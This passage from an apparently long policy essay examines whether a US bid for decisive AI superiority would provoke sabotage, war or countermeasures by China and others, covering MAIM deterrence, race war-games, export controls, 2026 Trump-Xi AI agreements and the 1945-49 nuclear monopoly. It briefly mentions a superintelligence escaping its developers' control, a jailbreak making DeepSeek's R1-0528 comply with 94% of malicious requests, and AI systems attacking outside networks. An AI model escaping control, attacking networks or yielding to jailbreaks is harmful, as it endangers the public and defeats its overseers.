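Some writers think the threat of attack could create stability. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, and the technology executive Alexandr Wang described what they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If one state tried to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project, covertly at first and by attacking data centres if necessary. Because every state would expect this, none would try. They argued that rivals would have reason to act whether or not the leader could control its AI, because a superintelligence that escaped control would threaten them too.

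The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could attack the other without being destroyed in return. In realist terms, MAIM would check the leader from outside before it became too strong for any other check to work. When critics called the threat of sabotage coercive, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, published in AI Frontiers, that the bid for total dominance was the coercive act. They described the threat to sabotage it as "an effort to maintain some balance of power".

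In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND thinks MAIM reverses the Cold War logic it is compared to. Each superpower had a second-strike force, so neither could gain by striking first and both could wait. Under MAIM, each side must stay ready to strike first. Mazarr and two colleagues warned that governments would watch each other's AI projects with something close to paranoia, in a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

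The threat also needs a recognisable trigger. A nuclear detonation is obvious, but no single event marks the point at which an AI project becomes intolerable to rivals. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that monitoring another country's progress is harder than the proposal's supporters admit. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* agrees that states can't be expected to do nothing, but finds the proposed red lines unclear and impossible to monitor. A leader could add computing power each month and train slightly larger models each time, and its rivals would never have an obvious moment to object.

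Oscar Delaney offers a partial answer in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. Russia doesn't know exactly what one of its drones would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but the uncertainty still makes it more careful. A worried rival could also begin with minor cyberattacks and escalate gradually, which would show the leader where the limits were and leave time to negotiate. This seems right if AI progress takes years, but there may be no time for a series of warnings if the dangerous stage lasts a few months.

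Critics also doubt that sabotage would work. Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Delaney replies that computing power is still very centralised, so an attacker could delay the leader by damaging only part of it. Governments have started to regard data centres as military targets. In March 2026, during its conflict with the United States, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. American strategists have begun to discuss strikes on Chinese data centres before China develops AGI. But Iran was already in a conflict and hit small neighbours that have no nuclear weapons, which is much easier than attacking Virginia or Texas in peacetime.

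Secrecy is another problem, and Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* lists it among the differences from nuclear deterrence. It is often hard to tell who carried out an act of sabotage. An attacker that wants to avoid a war will prefer to stay hidden, but if a training run fails and nobody knows why, the leader learns nothing about what its rivals will tolerate and tries again.

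Delaney has put rough numbers on the whole theory:

- There is a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence.
- If it does expect this, there is a 60% chance that it will attack effectively enough to delay American AI by at least six months.
- If it attacks, there is a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war.

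Multiplying the three gives about a 25% chance that MAIM restrains the United States. The same figures give a 42% chance that China fears disempowerment and attacks effectively, and a 17% chance that it does both but the United States refuses to back down. These are one researcher's guesses, and 42% looks high to anyone who thinks nuclear deterrence works. But they raise the possibility that rivals might attack without stopping the leader.

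The leader can prepare for sabotage. RAND's "AGI Rideout" strategy would deter AI-fuelled conflict by making American AI infrastructure more resilient. Mazarr likewise wants the United States to disperse, conceal and harden its sites and keep spare capacity, while promising not to attack China's sites. In the bargaining example, such protection reduces the chance that an attack succeeds. Once that chance falls below 20%, a rival that gives up 1 by attacking does better to wait, even if it is about to lose everything.

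However, if the leader announces that it will move its data centres underground over the next three years, the rival learns that an attack will work much better now than later. Hardening could therefore provoke the attack it was meant to prevent. If hardening succeeded, the leader would have removed one of the last external checks on its rise. Mazarr's pledge of restraint is meant to offset rivals' fear of that outcome, but it faces the commitment problem again.

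### What players do in race simulations

No state has come close enough to decisive AI superiority to test whether rivals would use sabotage or force to stop it, so some researchers have turned to games. Ross Gruetzemacher of Wichita State University and several colleagues created Intelligence Rising, a role-playing exercise about a race to build very powerful AI. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) says the game usually has four teams, which represent governments such as China and the United States and companies such as OpenAI or DeepSeek.

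In 2024 Gruetzemacher and colleagues reviewed 43 games from the previous four years, drawing on the experience of the people who ran them. International agreements often emerged during play but did not always hold. States in second place regularly ended up in direct military conflict with the leader, a finding that Katzke and Futerman cite. The reviewers explained that a state in this position "will likely feel justified in launching such attacks" if no treaty protects its independence after the leader deploys its AI. Without using a formula, the players had arrived at something close to the commitment problem.

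The games are weaker evidence about how often real governments would attack. A player who starts a war does not risk losing a city. The exercise also ends after an afternoon, so a team that is behind has good reason to gamble in the last hour, whereas a real government would face the consequences. Because the game is about a race to transformative AI, players can't dismiss the idea as hype, as a real politburo might, so the results show what people tend to do once they accept the premise. The games were also played before AI systems did much of the work of AI research, so we can't infer from them how officials who have seen this happen would play.

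Philip Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, used game theory instead of human players. In this RAND model, the two sides mostly end up sabotaging each other, and the option of a preemptive strike makes the contest less stable. Adding shared dangers, such as misuse or AI that doesn't do what its developers intended, can create conditions for cooperation. Mutual sabotage is probably a more realistic outcome for countries with nuclear weapons than the wars in Intelligence Rising, because an attacker risks much less with sabotage than with open war.

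### Why rivals might not act

Fearon himself does not think AI justifies a preventive attack. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), he argues that AGI is unlikely to end any nuclear power's vulnerability to nuclear attack. If so, the fall in a rival's strength (the s in the example) would be too small to cause panic. He compares conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. A state that falls behind in AI can still bid high when its survival is at stake.

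He may well be right about the technology, at least for the next several years, but rivals will act on what they believe. Karl Mueller, in the same collection, warns that fear of a rival's imminent ability to launch a disarming strike could lead a state to attack, even if such a strike remained technically infeasible. Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, examine the conditions that make such an attack more likely. According to the newsletter Import AI's summary, they conclude that the race does make war more likely "if people believe in powerful AI".

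At present, many influential people in China do not seem to believe in it strongly enough. Delaney thinks they are more likely than their counterparts in the United States to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. Mazarr finds that most reports on official thinking in Beijing describe a gradual competition, with no approaching moment of defeat. Delaney's 70% estimate for Chinese fear is a forecast of how opinion will change as AI advances.

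Disbelief would have to be quite firm to prevent an attack. In the bargaining example, suppose the rival is unsure whether its chance of success will collapse to 5% or stay at 40%. If attacking costs 1, it should attack once it thinks the collapse is more than about 26% likely. If attacking costs 2, the threshold is 44%. A rival can therefore think that the leader will probably fail and still find it rational to strike. If people who worry about superintelligence convince Chinese leaders that it is possible, those leaders might become more willing to agree on limits, or more willing to attack.

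Fear of retaliation is a stronger reason to expect restraint. In the example, the rival would wait if it expected attacking to bring losses of 3 or more, however certain it was of decline, and a nuclear war would bring far greater losses. Preventive attacks on weapons programmes have generally hit countries that could not respond with nuclear weapons. Israel bombed an unfinished reactor in Iraq in 1981, and the Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010. The United States is a much more dangerous target, and Chinese leaders would have to assume that a missile strike on American soil would bring a severe response.

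By this reasoning, the leader is much safer from open attack than from sabotage. States already hack one another constantly without going to war. A Chinese agency that corrupted an American training run, or paid criminals to cut a cable, might reasonably expect only an angry statement and some sanctions. Mueller points out in his chapter that threats of punishment work badly against an attacker who can plausibly deny responsibility. Sabotage is therefore the most likely preventive action, but it is also the least likely to stop a determined leader. It might delay the leader by some months, and it would make both governments angrier.

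Rivals could also notice too late. Delaney observes that if AI improves very fast, China may be caught unawares, and if it improves slowly, the United States may never gain a decisive advantage. Preventive action makes most sense in between, if a takeoff lasts from several months to a few years. Mazarr expects progress to be slow and uneven, with many small steps and no single moment when any country could impose its will. By Powell's reasoning, such gradual progress should make a deal easier. But it might also mean that no one step seems worth a war, so the rival accepts each one until it has no good options left.

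Experts disagree about whether speed makes the waiting period more dangerous. In the collection's opening chapters, Sarah Kreps argues that most of the danger comes from a long period in which nobody knows how close anyone is, so a faster and more open race could be safer. Miles Brundage thinks speed leads to cut corners and accidents, and that a government that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent may feel an "imperative to strike first". Kreps's proposal depends on openness, which competing governments have little reason to provide, and a fast race in secret would combine the uncertainty she describes with the risks Brundage attributes to speed.

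So an American government that seeks decisive AI superiority should expect theft and sabotage, but not a deliberate Chinese attack on its territory while China is still a close competitor. The risk of open war would increase if the American lead grew to years, if Beijing came to believe that its second-strike force would soon be useless, and if American leaders kept describing permanent superiority as their goal.

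The risk of sabotage or force would also increase during a crisis over something else. Germany feared Russia's growth before 1914 but did not attack until a crisis arose over Serbia. It then took a much bigger risk than it might otherwise have taken, partly because it expected to be weaker later. A crisis over Taiwan could have the same effect on China. Delaney notes that attacks on American data centres would look far less outlandish if the two countries were already fighting over the island. A Chinese government that expected to be helpless in three years might also be less careful to avoid that fight.

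## Would countermeasures by rivals and allies defeat the strategy's aims?

Sabotage and war would be the most dangerous responses to a superiority strategy, but other states can also build their own chips, release their own models for free, buy from other suppliers or refuse to sign agreements. The United States could stay ahead despite this and still not get what the strategy's supporters want from a lead: security, extra time for safety work, favourable terms with China and the spread of democratic norms.

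### Why defensive steps frighten other countries

The security dilemma, which the political scientist John Herz named in 1950, is the situation in which steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe and lead them to respond. Robert Jervis, in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978), argued that its severity depends on whether attacking is easier than defending, and on whether outsiders can tell offensive preparations from defensive ones. A state can build a fortress without alarming its neighbours, because a fortress can't be used to invade them. Bombers do alarm them, because they don't know whether the state means to retaliate or to strike first. If attacking is also easier than defending, two states that only want to be left alone may still arm against each other.

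AI does badly on the second of these tests because the same chips can train a medical model one week and search for flaws in another country's power grid the next, and outsiders can't see the difference. In April 2026 Anthropic released its model Mythos Preview to selected partners to help them repair their software, and the makers of the Firefox browser then fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. A Chinese cybersecurity analyst wrote that China was still sharpening its swords while the other side had mounted "a fully automatic Gatling gun". The model can be used for both defence and attack, because finding a flaw is the first step towards either fixing it or exploiting it. Americans have the same difficulty judging China's AI, since China's army, according to Anthropic, uses DeepSeek's commercial models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles.

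It is less clear whether AI favours attack. A tool that finds software flaws helps the defender if the defender patches them first, and cheap drones have helped both sides in recent wars.

US export controls on chips are more alarming to China than new American data centres. A data centre in Texas strengthens the United States without reducing China's own capabilities. The controls are meant to leave China with less computing power than it would otherwise have, and Chinese officials hardly need to guess at that intention.

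The security dilemma may be the wrong diagnosis. Randall Schweller, a realist, objected in 1996 that the dilemma describes a tragedy between states that all want only security. If one of them really does want dominance, the others are right to fear it. Supporters of a superiority strategy may have defensive motives, such as fear of what the Chinese Communist Party would do with superintelligence. But they seek safety through an advantage that would leave China unable to resist, and explaining their motives more clearly would not make that advantage less threatening.

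### How China has responded

China's biggest response is trying to stop needing American chips. After the Shenzhen summit in November 2026, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Chinese customers had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced they could buy with a licence, because China was trying to build its own. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also reports that he thinks the Chinese chips are probably many years behind. If he is right on both points, China is accepting weaker AI now in return for independence later. That would help the American lead in the short run, but Washington would slowly lose the ability to threaten to cut China off.

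Open-weight models are another response. *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026) describes Moonshot's Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, as the largest open-source model in the world. Washington cannot recall a model that thousands of foreign companies have already downloaded. Chinese companies also have a commercial reason to publish their models. They are short of chips, and a customer that runs a model on its own hardware uses none of theirs.

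China's government has framed its opposition to American dominance as a matter of fairness. In June a foreign ministry spokesperson said that major countries should not own AI, as Global Times' *AI should not be owned by major countries* (2026) reported. Xi Jinping was more pointed at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July, where he said that AI development should not be "a solo performance by a single country" and objected to placing one country's security over that of others, according to Gulf Times' *China's Xi says AI should not be dominated by one country* (2026). His objection about security is close to a textbook statement of the security dilemma. Ma (2026), in *Xi Jinping warns against creating 'new historical injustices' in AI era*, took Xi's attendance as a sign that Beijing was making AI a pillar of its geopolitical strategy.

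*AI becomes the new arms race* (2026) reported in September that Victor Gao gave the bluntest version at a conference in Malaysia. "China will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance," he said. He thought open-source AI could help prevent such dominance, and that China's control of rare earths could keep Washington from turning better AI into weapons. Gao is vice-president of a think tank, the Centre for China and Globalisation, but holds no government post, so his statement does not commit Beijing to anything, and Xi's milder sentence is better evidence of policy.

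Some Chinese experts regard even American calls to slow down as containment. Chen (2026) quoted several of them in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, published after Amodei's September essay on pacing. Xin Qiang of Fudan University warned against using AI governance to lock in existing advantages or constrain other countries' development. China's foreign ministry accused Amodei of fear-mongering. Chen writes for Global Times, a state newspaper that is selective about the experts it quotes, and Chinese researchers who worry about AI safety may well think differently in private. Still, the suspicion has some basis, since Amodei did want to keep the American lead.

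### How much of this is a reaction?

Anthropic points out that Beijing began pouring money into chips years before the export controls, and the dates bear it out.

| Year | Chinese programmes | American controls |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | National investment fund for chip companies | |
| 2015 | Made in China 2025, an industrial plan that includes chips | Block on Intel processors for Chinese supercomputing centres |
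| 2017 | Plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 | |
| 2018–19 | Second round of the chip fund | Bans on sales to the telecoms companies ZTE and Huawei |
| 2022 | | Broad controls on advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment |
| 2024 | Third round of the chip fund, about as large as the first two together | Controls on the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need |
| 2026 | | Licences for chip sales to five more countries |

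American controls therefore did not create China's ambition, and some of the language around it is older still. Xi warned in July of "new historical injustices" in AI. CNA's *Xi Jinping warns of 'new historical injustice' in AI* (2026) reports that analysts trace the phrase to a long-standing Chinese story about the consequences of falling behind in earlier technological revolutions.

A country can respond to its dependence on others before anyone exploits it. Waltz argued in 1979 that states under anarchy try to control what they depend on, or to depend on it less. China relied on chips from companies that Washington could influence, which was reason enough to start a chip fund in 2014. The danger of this reliance became more obvious in 2018, when a ban on American parts forced ZTE to halt most of its business within weeks.

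The controls probably changed the behaviour of Chinese companies more than that of the Chinese government. Beijing had subsidised domestic chips for years, but Chinese AI developers kept buying Nvidia's because they were better. Once those developers could no longer rely on getting their next order, Huawei gained customers it had not won through subsidies alone. China would probably have tried to build advanced chips and leading models anyway, and the controls probably made it try harder.

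A rival that tries harder in response to export controls may still not catch up. Anthropic cites an executive at a big Chinese cloud company who called the effect of access to American chips "huge, really huge" and dismissed the idea that imports would slow China's drive for self-sufficiency. If the executive is right, the controls deprive China of a lot of computing power and add little to its motivation to become self-sufficient.

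Suppose, hypothetically, that the controls immediately halve China's computing power, but China responds by investing more, so that its computing power grows 2.5-fold a year instead of doubling. After ln 2 / ln 1.25, or about three years, China has as much computing power as it would have had without the controls, and from then on it has more. If the extra investment raises growth only to 2.2-fold a year, catching up takes about seven years. A strategy like Aschenbrenner's, which needs a lead for a few decisive years, could succeed in either case. A durable lead of the kind Anthropic describes is more vulnerable because China's response has time to take effect.

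### Security and time for safety work

A lead in AI probably makes the United States safer from hackers, as the Firefox repairs suggest. China could undo that benefit with better hacking tools of its own, but it would first need to catch up in AI.

Nuclear weapons are a harder problem, and China's best countermeasure there may have little to do with AI. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that China had about 290 warheads in 2019 and at least 600 in early 2025. The build-up started before anyone was close to using AI to hunt submarines, and it has several likely causes, including American missile defences. But it also raises the number of weapons that an AI-assisted first strike would have to find. A Chinese government that feared such a strike could build still more and keep more of them ready to launch at short notice. The United States would then have the best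 AI in the world but be worse off on the strategy's most important aim, because it would face more missiles that could be launched sooner.

A lead provides a safety margin only if the leader is willing to give up some of it for safety. Anthropic argues that a close race would push companies to release models without proper testing and make governments reluctant to regulate. This is the strongest reason for wanting a lead. But in September 2026 the United States already had a lead of months, and President Trump used it as a reason against new rules. Chen reports that when asked whether the industry should slow down or face tighter regulation, Trump replied that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way. House Speaker Mike Johnson supported some safety measures but also warned against losing the American lead.

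Anthropic could answer that a lead of months is too short for a government to relax, and that a two-year lead would be different. That might be true, but a government that fears losing a small lead may also fear losing a large one, particularly if it has come to see the lead as the source of its security. China can keep that fear alive by staying in the race, even if it never overtakes anyone.

China's response could also make the margin less useful, even if American developers used all of it for safety work. According to Anthropic, only three of 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of last year. In a US government test, a common jailbreaking technique made DeepSeek's R1-0528 comply with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. A follower under pressure to catch up has little reason to improve its safeguards, and anyone can strip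 the remaining ones from an open-weight model. Careless developers would then have models nearly as dangerous as those of the careful developers at the frontier, only a few months later.

### The countries in between

Whether democratic norms spread depends largely on countries that have no frontier models. Many are hedging, staying close to one power while keeping other options open. In 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for very large AI data centres, and South Korea picked five teams of companies to build national AI models. Swiss universities released an open model. These efforts fit the term "leash-slipping", which Christopher Layne's 2006 article used for states that want enough strength to act independently of a dominant power they don't expect to attack them. None of these countries is balancing against the United States in Waltz's sense.

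Allies have practical reasons to seek alternatives to American models. Gulf Times notes that OpenAI and Anthropic temporarily withheld their latest models in 2026 because the US government feared that hackers would use them. The decision may have been right, but a hospital in Lyon that relied on the next release had no say in it. A growing number of foreign companies, including the German engineering group Siemens, have adopted Chinese open models because they perform well, cost less and are easy to customise.

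The latest chip rule gives some governments another reason to hedge. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that on 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted sales of AI chips to certain foreign data centres and required licences for five more countries. Washington wanted to stop Chinese companies from renting American chips overseas (ABC News, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, 2026). Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) lists the five countries as Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil. Singapore is a close American security partner. Indonesia and 28 other countries agreed in July to set up a China-backed World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation in Shanghai, and Thailand's prime minister attended the conference where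 Xi spoke.

For now these countries have few alternatives. Europe's and South Korea's national projects run mostly on Nvidia chips, and Huawei can't make enough chips for China, let alone Brazil. Using a Chinese model doesn't mean adopting Chinese norms. Siemens can download one, remove the censorship and run it in Munich. So hedging has not yet broken up the coalition that Amodei hopes for, though it has made members and possible recruits harder to command.

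Anthropic hopes that democracies will use their lead to set the rules for AI, but Washington may be doing more damage to this aim than Beijing is. The Trump administration doesn't want many international rules. Its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has said that dialogue must not drift towards global governance, and the administration has asked the G20 not to govern AI, according to The Next Web's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). If Indonesia's government wants to help write such rules, it would most obviously turn to Shanghai.

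### Does a lead bring China to the table?

Anthropic claims that talks on AI safety go best when the United States has a large advantage, and that a lead would also win favourable terms on trade and strategic rivalry. The three meetings between Trump and Xi in 2026 are a first test of these claims.

At the second meeting, in Washington in September, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They also created a regular dialogue on AI. The United States had proposed the incident channel and had kept chip controls out of the talks, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). Berkowitz pointed out that nobody had said which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the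 other (*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent had said beforehand that the dialogue would let the two sides compare how they test advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump told NBC afterwards that he and Xi favoured at least "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). Bessent added that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, and not to let AI start major military action by itself. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither government has explained how this will work.

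The US Commerce Department issued its new rule on chip controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting. *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that China's foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion and that its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington enforced it. The summit still went ahead. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes an upbeat meeting that left the dispute over chips unsettled.

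China agreed to talk about AI while it was behind, and it kept talking while Washington tightened chip controls. Supporters of a lead can take some comfort from this, since any prediction that the controls would make safety talks impossible has so far been wrong.

The same events also fit the view that the United States negotiated with China because China was close behind. Sedensky (2026) reported in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* that Bessent wanted more transparency "between the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers", and the United States would have had little reason to set up a hotline with a distant No. 2. By most published measures, the gap between American and Chinese models narrowed in the year these agreements were reached, the opposite of what we would expect if Anthropic's claim were right. This is weak evidence, however. AI systems attacked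 outside networks that summer, both governments wanted to preserve a trade truce, and Trump likes summits. Any of these could explain the timing better than the size of the lead does.

The Cold War record is also mixed. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline and banned most nuclear tests in 1963, when the United States had several times as many warheads. They did not agree to limit their missiles until 1972, after the Soviet Union had largely caught up. A weaker country can accept a hotline, which helps both sides, much more easily than a weapons limit that would keep it behind.

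The 2026 agreements all require relatively little of either side. They don't limit the size of models, the speed of research or the number of chips. The promise on military AI extends a commitment from November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Because neither side conceded much, we can't tell from these agreements whether strength wins concessions.

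Anthropic's argument also assumes that the leading country wants safety talks and the follower has to be pressed into them, which fits poorly with the positions Trump and Xi have taken. Xi called for safeguards at the September summit while Trump resisted them, according to the headline of The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). On the morning of that meeting, Trump said that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026). The two divided in much the same way at Shenzhen, where Trump opposed global regulation, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xi's position may be self-interested, since the country in second place gains from rules that slow the first, but a leading country that doesn't want rules can still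 use its strength to refuse them.

Favourable terms on harder questions seem more distant, because China has leverage that better AI models don't remove. In October 2025 it announced sweeping controls on rare earths, which American factories need for motors, magnets and weapons. The United States had to trade despite its lead in AI. Within a month it agreed to suspend for a year a new rule extending its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, and China suspended its new controls in return.

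A lead of 12 to 24 months over China would give it more reason to want a deal, but also more reason to fear that signing one would keep it permanently in second place.

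## What does the American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949 show?

The United States was the only nuclear power from July 1945, when it tested the first atomic bomb, until 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own. No other episode comes as close to what superiority strategies seek. A democracy whose main rival was a dictatorship had sole possession of a revolutionary weapon and offered to give it up on terms that it wrote. Supporters of a superiority strategy can point out that the United States did not use the bomb to conquer anyone, while realists can point out that the Soviet Union raced to end the monopoly and did so in about four years.

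### A monopoly with few bombs

The official figures come from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993). Some older unofficial tables give higher figures.

| Year | American bombs | Total explosive power (megatons) |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 |
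| 1950 | 299 | 9.53 |

The early arsenal was even weaker than these numbers suggest. In early 1947 it consisted of unassembled parts, and a large team needed about two days to put one bomb together.

Military planners had big ambitions for the bomb from the start. Within weeks of Japan's surrender, Lauris Norstad (1945), an air force general, circulated a study based on the assumption that the United States must be ready to attack any other world power or combination of powers. By 1949 planners expected less of the bomb. In May of that year, six officers led by Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon assessed the current war plan, TROJAN, which called for attacks on 70 Soviet target areas in about 30 days. In *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort*, Harmon, Rice and colleagues (1949) predicted that the bombing would kill up to 2.7 million people, cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40% and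 gradually leave Soviet forces short of fuel. But they also predicted that the government would not surrender, that most of the population would unite against the United States, and that the Soviet army could still advance quickly into parts of Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East.

This estimate was generous, because the officers had to assume that every bomb reached its target. They also had no obvious wish to understate the bomb's value. Two came from each of the army, navy and air force, and they thought the advantages of using it early in a war would be "transcending". But they did not think it could impose American will on the Soviet Union, so the monopoly fell short of the decisive superiority that some AI strategies seek.

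### Who wanted to exploit it

The United States launched no preventive war, although several prominent people urged one or came close to urging one. Leslie Groves, the general who had run the Manhattan Project, argued in January 1946 that a realistic United States would destroy the atomic capacity of any country that was not a firm ally before that country became a threat. In October 1948 Winston Churchill, then leader of the British opposition, wanted Western governments to press for a settlement with Moscow while they alone had the bomb.

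The British philosopher Bertrand Russell, who had gone to prison for his pacifist writing during the First World War, was a surprising advocate of using the monopoly against the Soviet Union. Scholars still dispute what he advocated. *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War* (Perkins, 1994) distinguishes between calling for war and calling for a threat of war unless the Soviet Union accepted international control of atomic energy, and asks whether Russell expected the threat to work. In a 1947 speech, Russell called it "highly probable" that Moscow would give way, and added that if it did not, a war in the next year or two might be short because only one side would have atomic bombs. In a private letter in May 1948, he still endorsed the threat but wrote, "I do not think the Russians will yield without war."

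Blitz, in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, agrees with Perkins that Russell's public aim was to prevent a war by threatening one. Lackey, in *Reply to Perkins on "Conditional Preventive War"*, maintains that Russell did call for preventive war. Russell's later statements don't settle the dispute, because he denied the charge for years but, when the BBC's John Freeman asked him about it in 1959, replied "It's entirely true, and I don't repent of it", according to The Spectator (1996).

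The distinction matters little to the country receiving such a threat. Russell told Freeman that nobody can threaten war without being prepared to have the bluff called. His argument, which is also familiar today, was that a dictatorship would soon have a terrible technology and that the democracies should use their few years' head start to establish a safe international order.

All these proposals came from the leading side, as is common in preventive war. The United States had a motive to strike because it was ahead but its relative strength was about to fall. A state with a large but temporary lead in AI could face the same temptation, especially if its leaders trusted nobody else with the technology.

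### Why American leaders declined

The fullest official reasoning about preventive war is in *NSC 68*, a secret National Security Council policy paper from April 1950. The monopoly had ended several months earlier, but the United States still had many times more bombs than the Soviet Union. *NSC 68* rejected preventive war partly because it would probably fail. It argued that bombing alone would not make the Kremlin surrender, and that Soviet forces could still dominate most or all of Eurasia. A long war would follow and destroy the free institutions of Western Europe that the United States wanted to protect.

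The paper also argued on moral grounds that a surprise attack would be "repugnant to many Americans" and that responsibility for it would be "morally corrosive". Many people, above all in Western Europe, would doubt that the war was just, which would make it harder to create a decent international order afterwards. The United States had also ruled out coercion short of war and, according to the paper, was "not prepared to threaten the use of our present atomic superiority" to extract agreements. It had come closest to such a threat in July 1948, when it sent about 60 B-29s to Britain during the Soviet blockade of Berlin. The B-29 was the type of aircraft that had bombed Hiroshima, but these had no equipment for carrying atomic bombs.

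Perkins writes that the Pentagon itself favoured preventive war between 1946 and 1950, and gives TROJAN as an example of a plan for a surprise attack. But Harmon and colleagues describe TROJAN as a plan for a war that Soviet aggression had forced upon the United States. The existence of a plan to bomb 70 cities does not show that the Pentagon wanted to start the war.

### Values, numbers or the Soviet army

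The small stockpile is a good explanation for American restraint in 1946 and 1947, when the United States had between nine and 13 bombs. The explanation becomes weaker as the stockpile grows. The United States had 1,703 bombs in 1954 and still did not attack, although by then the Soviet Union could retaliate with its own.

*Historical Trends on Preemption* concludes that a strong American moral aversion to starting wars was probably the main reason for American restraint. There is decent evidence for this. *NSC 68* was secret, so its moral argument against starting a war was not written to impress the public, though its drafters wanted money for a military build-up and had reason to make the alternatives look bad. President Truman also refused in July 1948 to hand the bombs over to the armed forces, telling officials that this was no ordinary military weapon because it killed women, children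 and unarmed people. But he had authorised the use of two of them against Japanese cities. American values seem to have discouraged starting a war much more than they discouraged killing civilians once a war had begun.

The most important explanation for the realist argument is the Soviet army. Both the Harmon committee and *NSC 68* expected it to overrun much of Europe whatever American bombers did. American officials treated the bomb as a counterweight to that army. *NSC 68* warned that an agreement on atomic energy would disarm the United States more than the Soviet Union, which would keep its advantage in conventional forces. An external check on the United States therefore remained throughout the monopoly, because Soviet forces could threaten America's friends in Europe even though they could not yet do much damage to America itself.

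These explanations are hard to separate because they all applied at once. The Soviet army and the shortage of bombs are probably enough to explain why there was no war. Values may do more to explain why Washington did not make the threats that Russell and Churchill wanted, which would have demanded less than fighting a war. The case is some evidence that a democracy with a frightening advantage can show restraint, but poor evidence of how one would behave if no one could hurt it or its allies.

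### More commitments, but for fear of a rival

American commitments abroad grew quickly. In 1947 Truman promised to support countries resisting communism, starting with $400 million for Greece and Turkey. The Marshall Plan followed in 1948 and gave Western Europe about $13 billion over four years. In April 1949 the United States joined NATO, its first peacetime military alliance outside the Western Hemisphere. *NSC 68* put foreign assistance at about 2% of national output, or some $5 billion a year.

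The timing of this expansion does not fit what Waltz expected from a state without rivals. The United States cut its armed forces from about 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.5 million in 1947, when its monopoly was most secure. It took on commitments as its fear of the Soviet Union grew, and often because European governments asked it to. The biggest expansion came after the monopoly ended. *NSC 68* called for a rapid military build-up and for covert operations to encourage "unrest and revolt" in Soviet satellites, and US military spending roughly tripled within three years of the outbreak of the Korean War in 1950.

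Waltz's account of caprice concerns a state with no major threat to focus on, but Truman's government faced a very large one in the Soviet Union. If anything, the episode suggests that having a rival doesn't necessarily keep a great power modest, since fear of a rival can add to its commitments at least as fast as having no rival can.

### The Soviet crash programme

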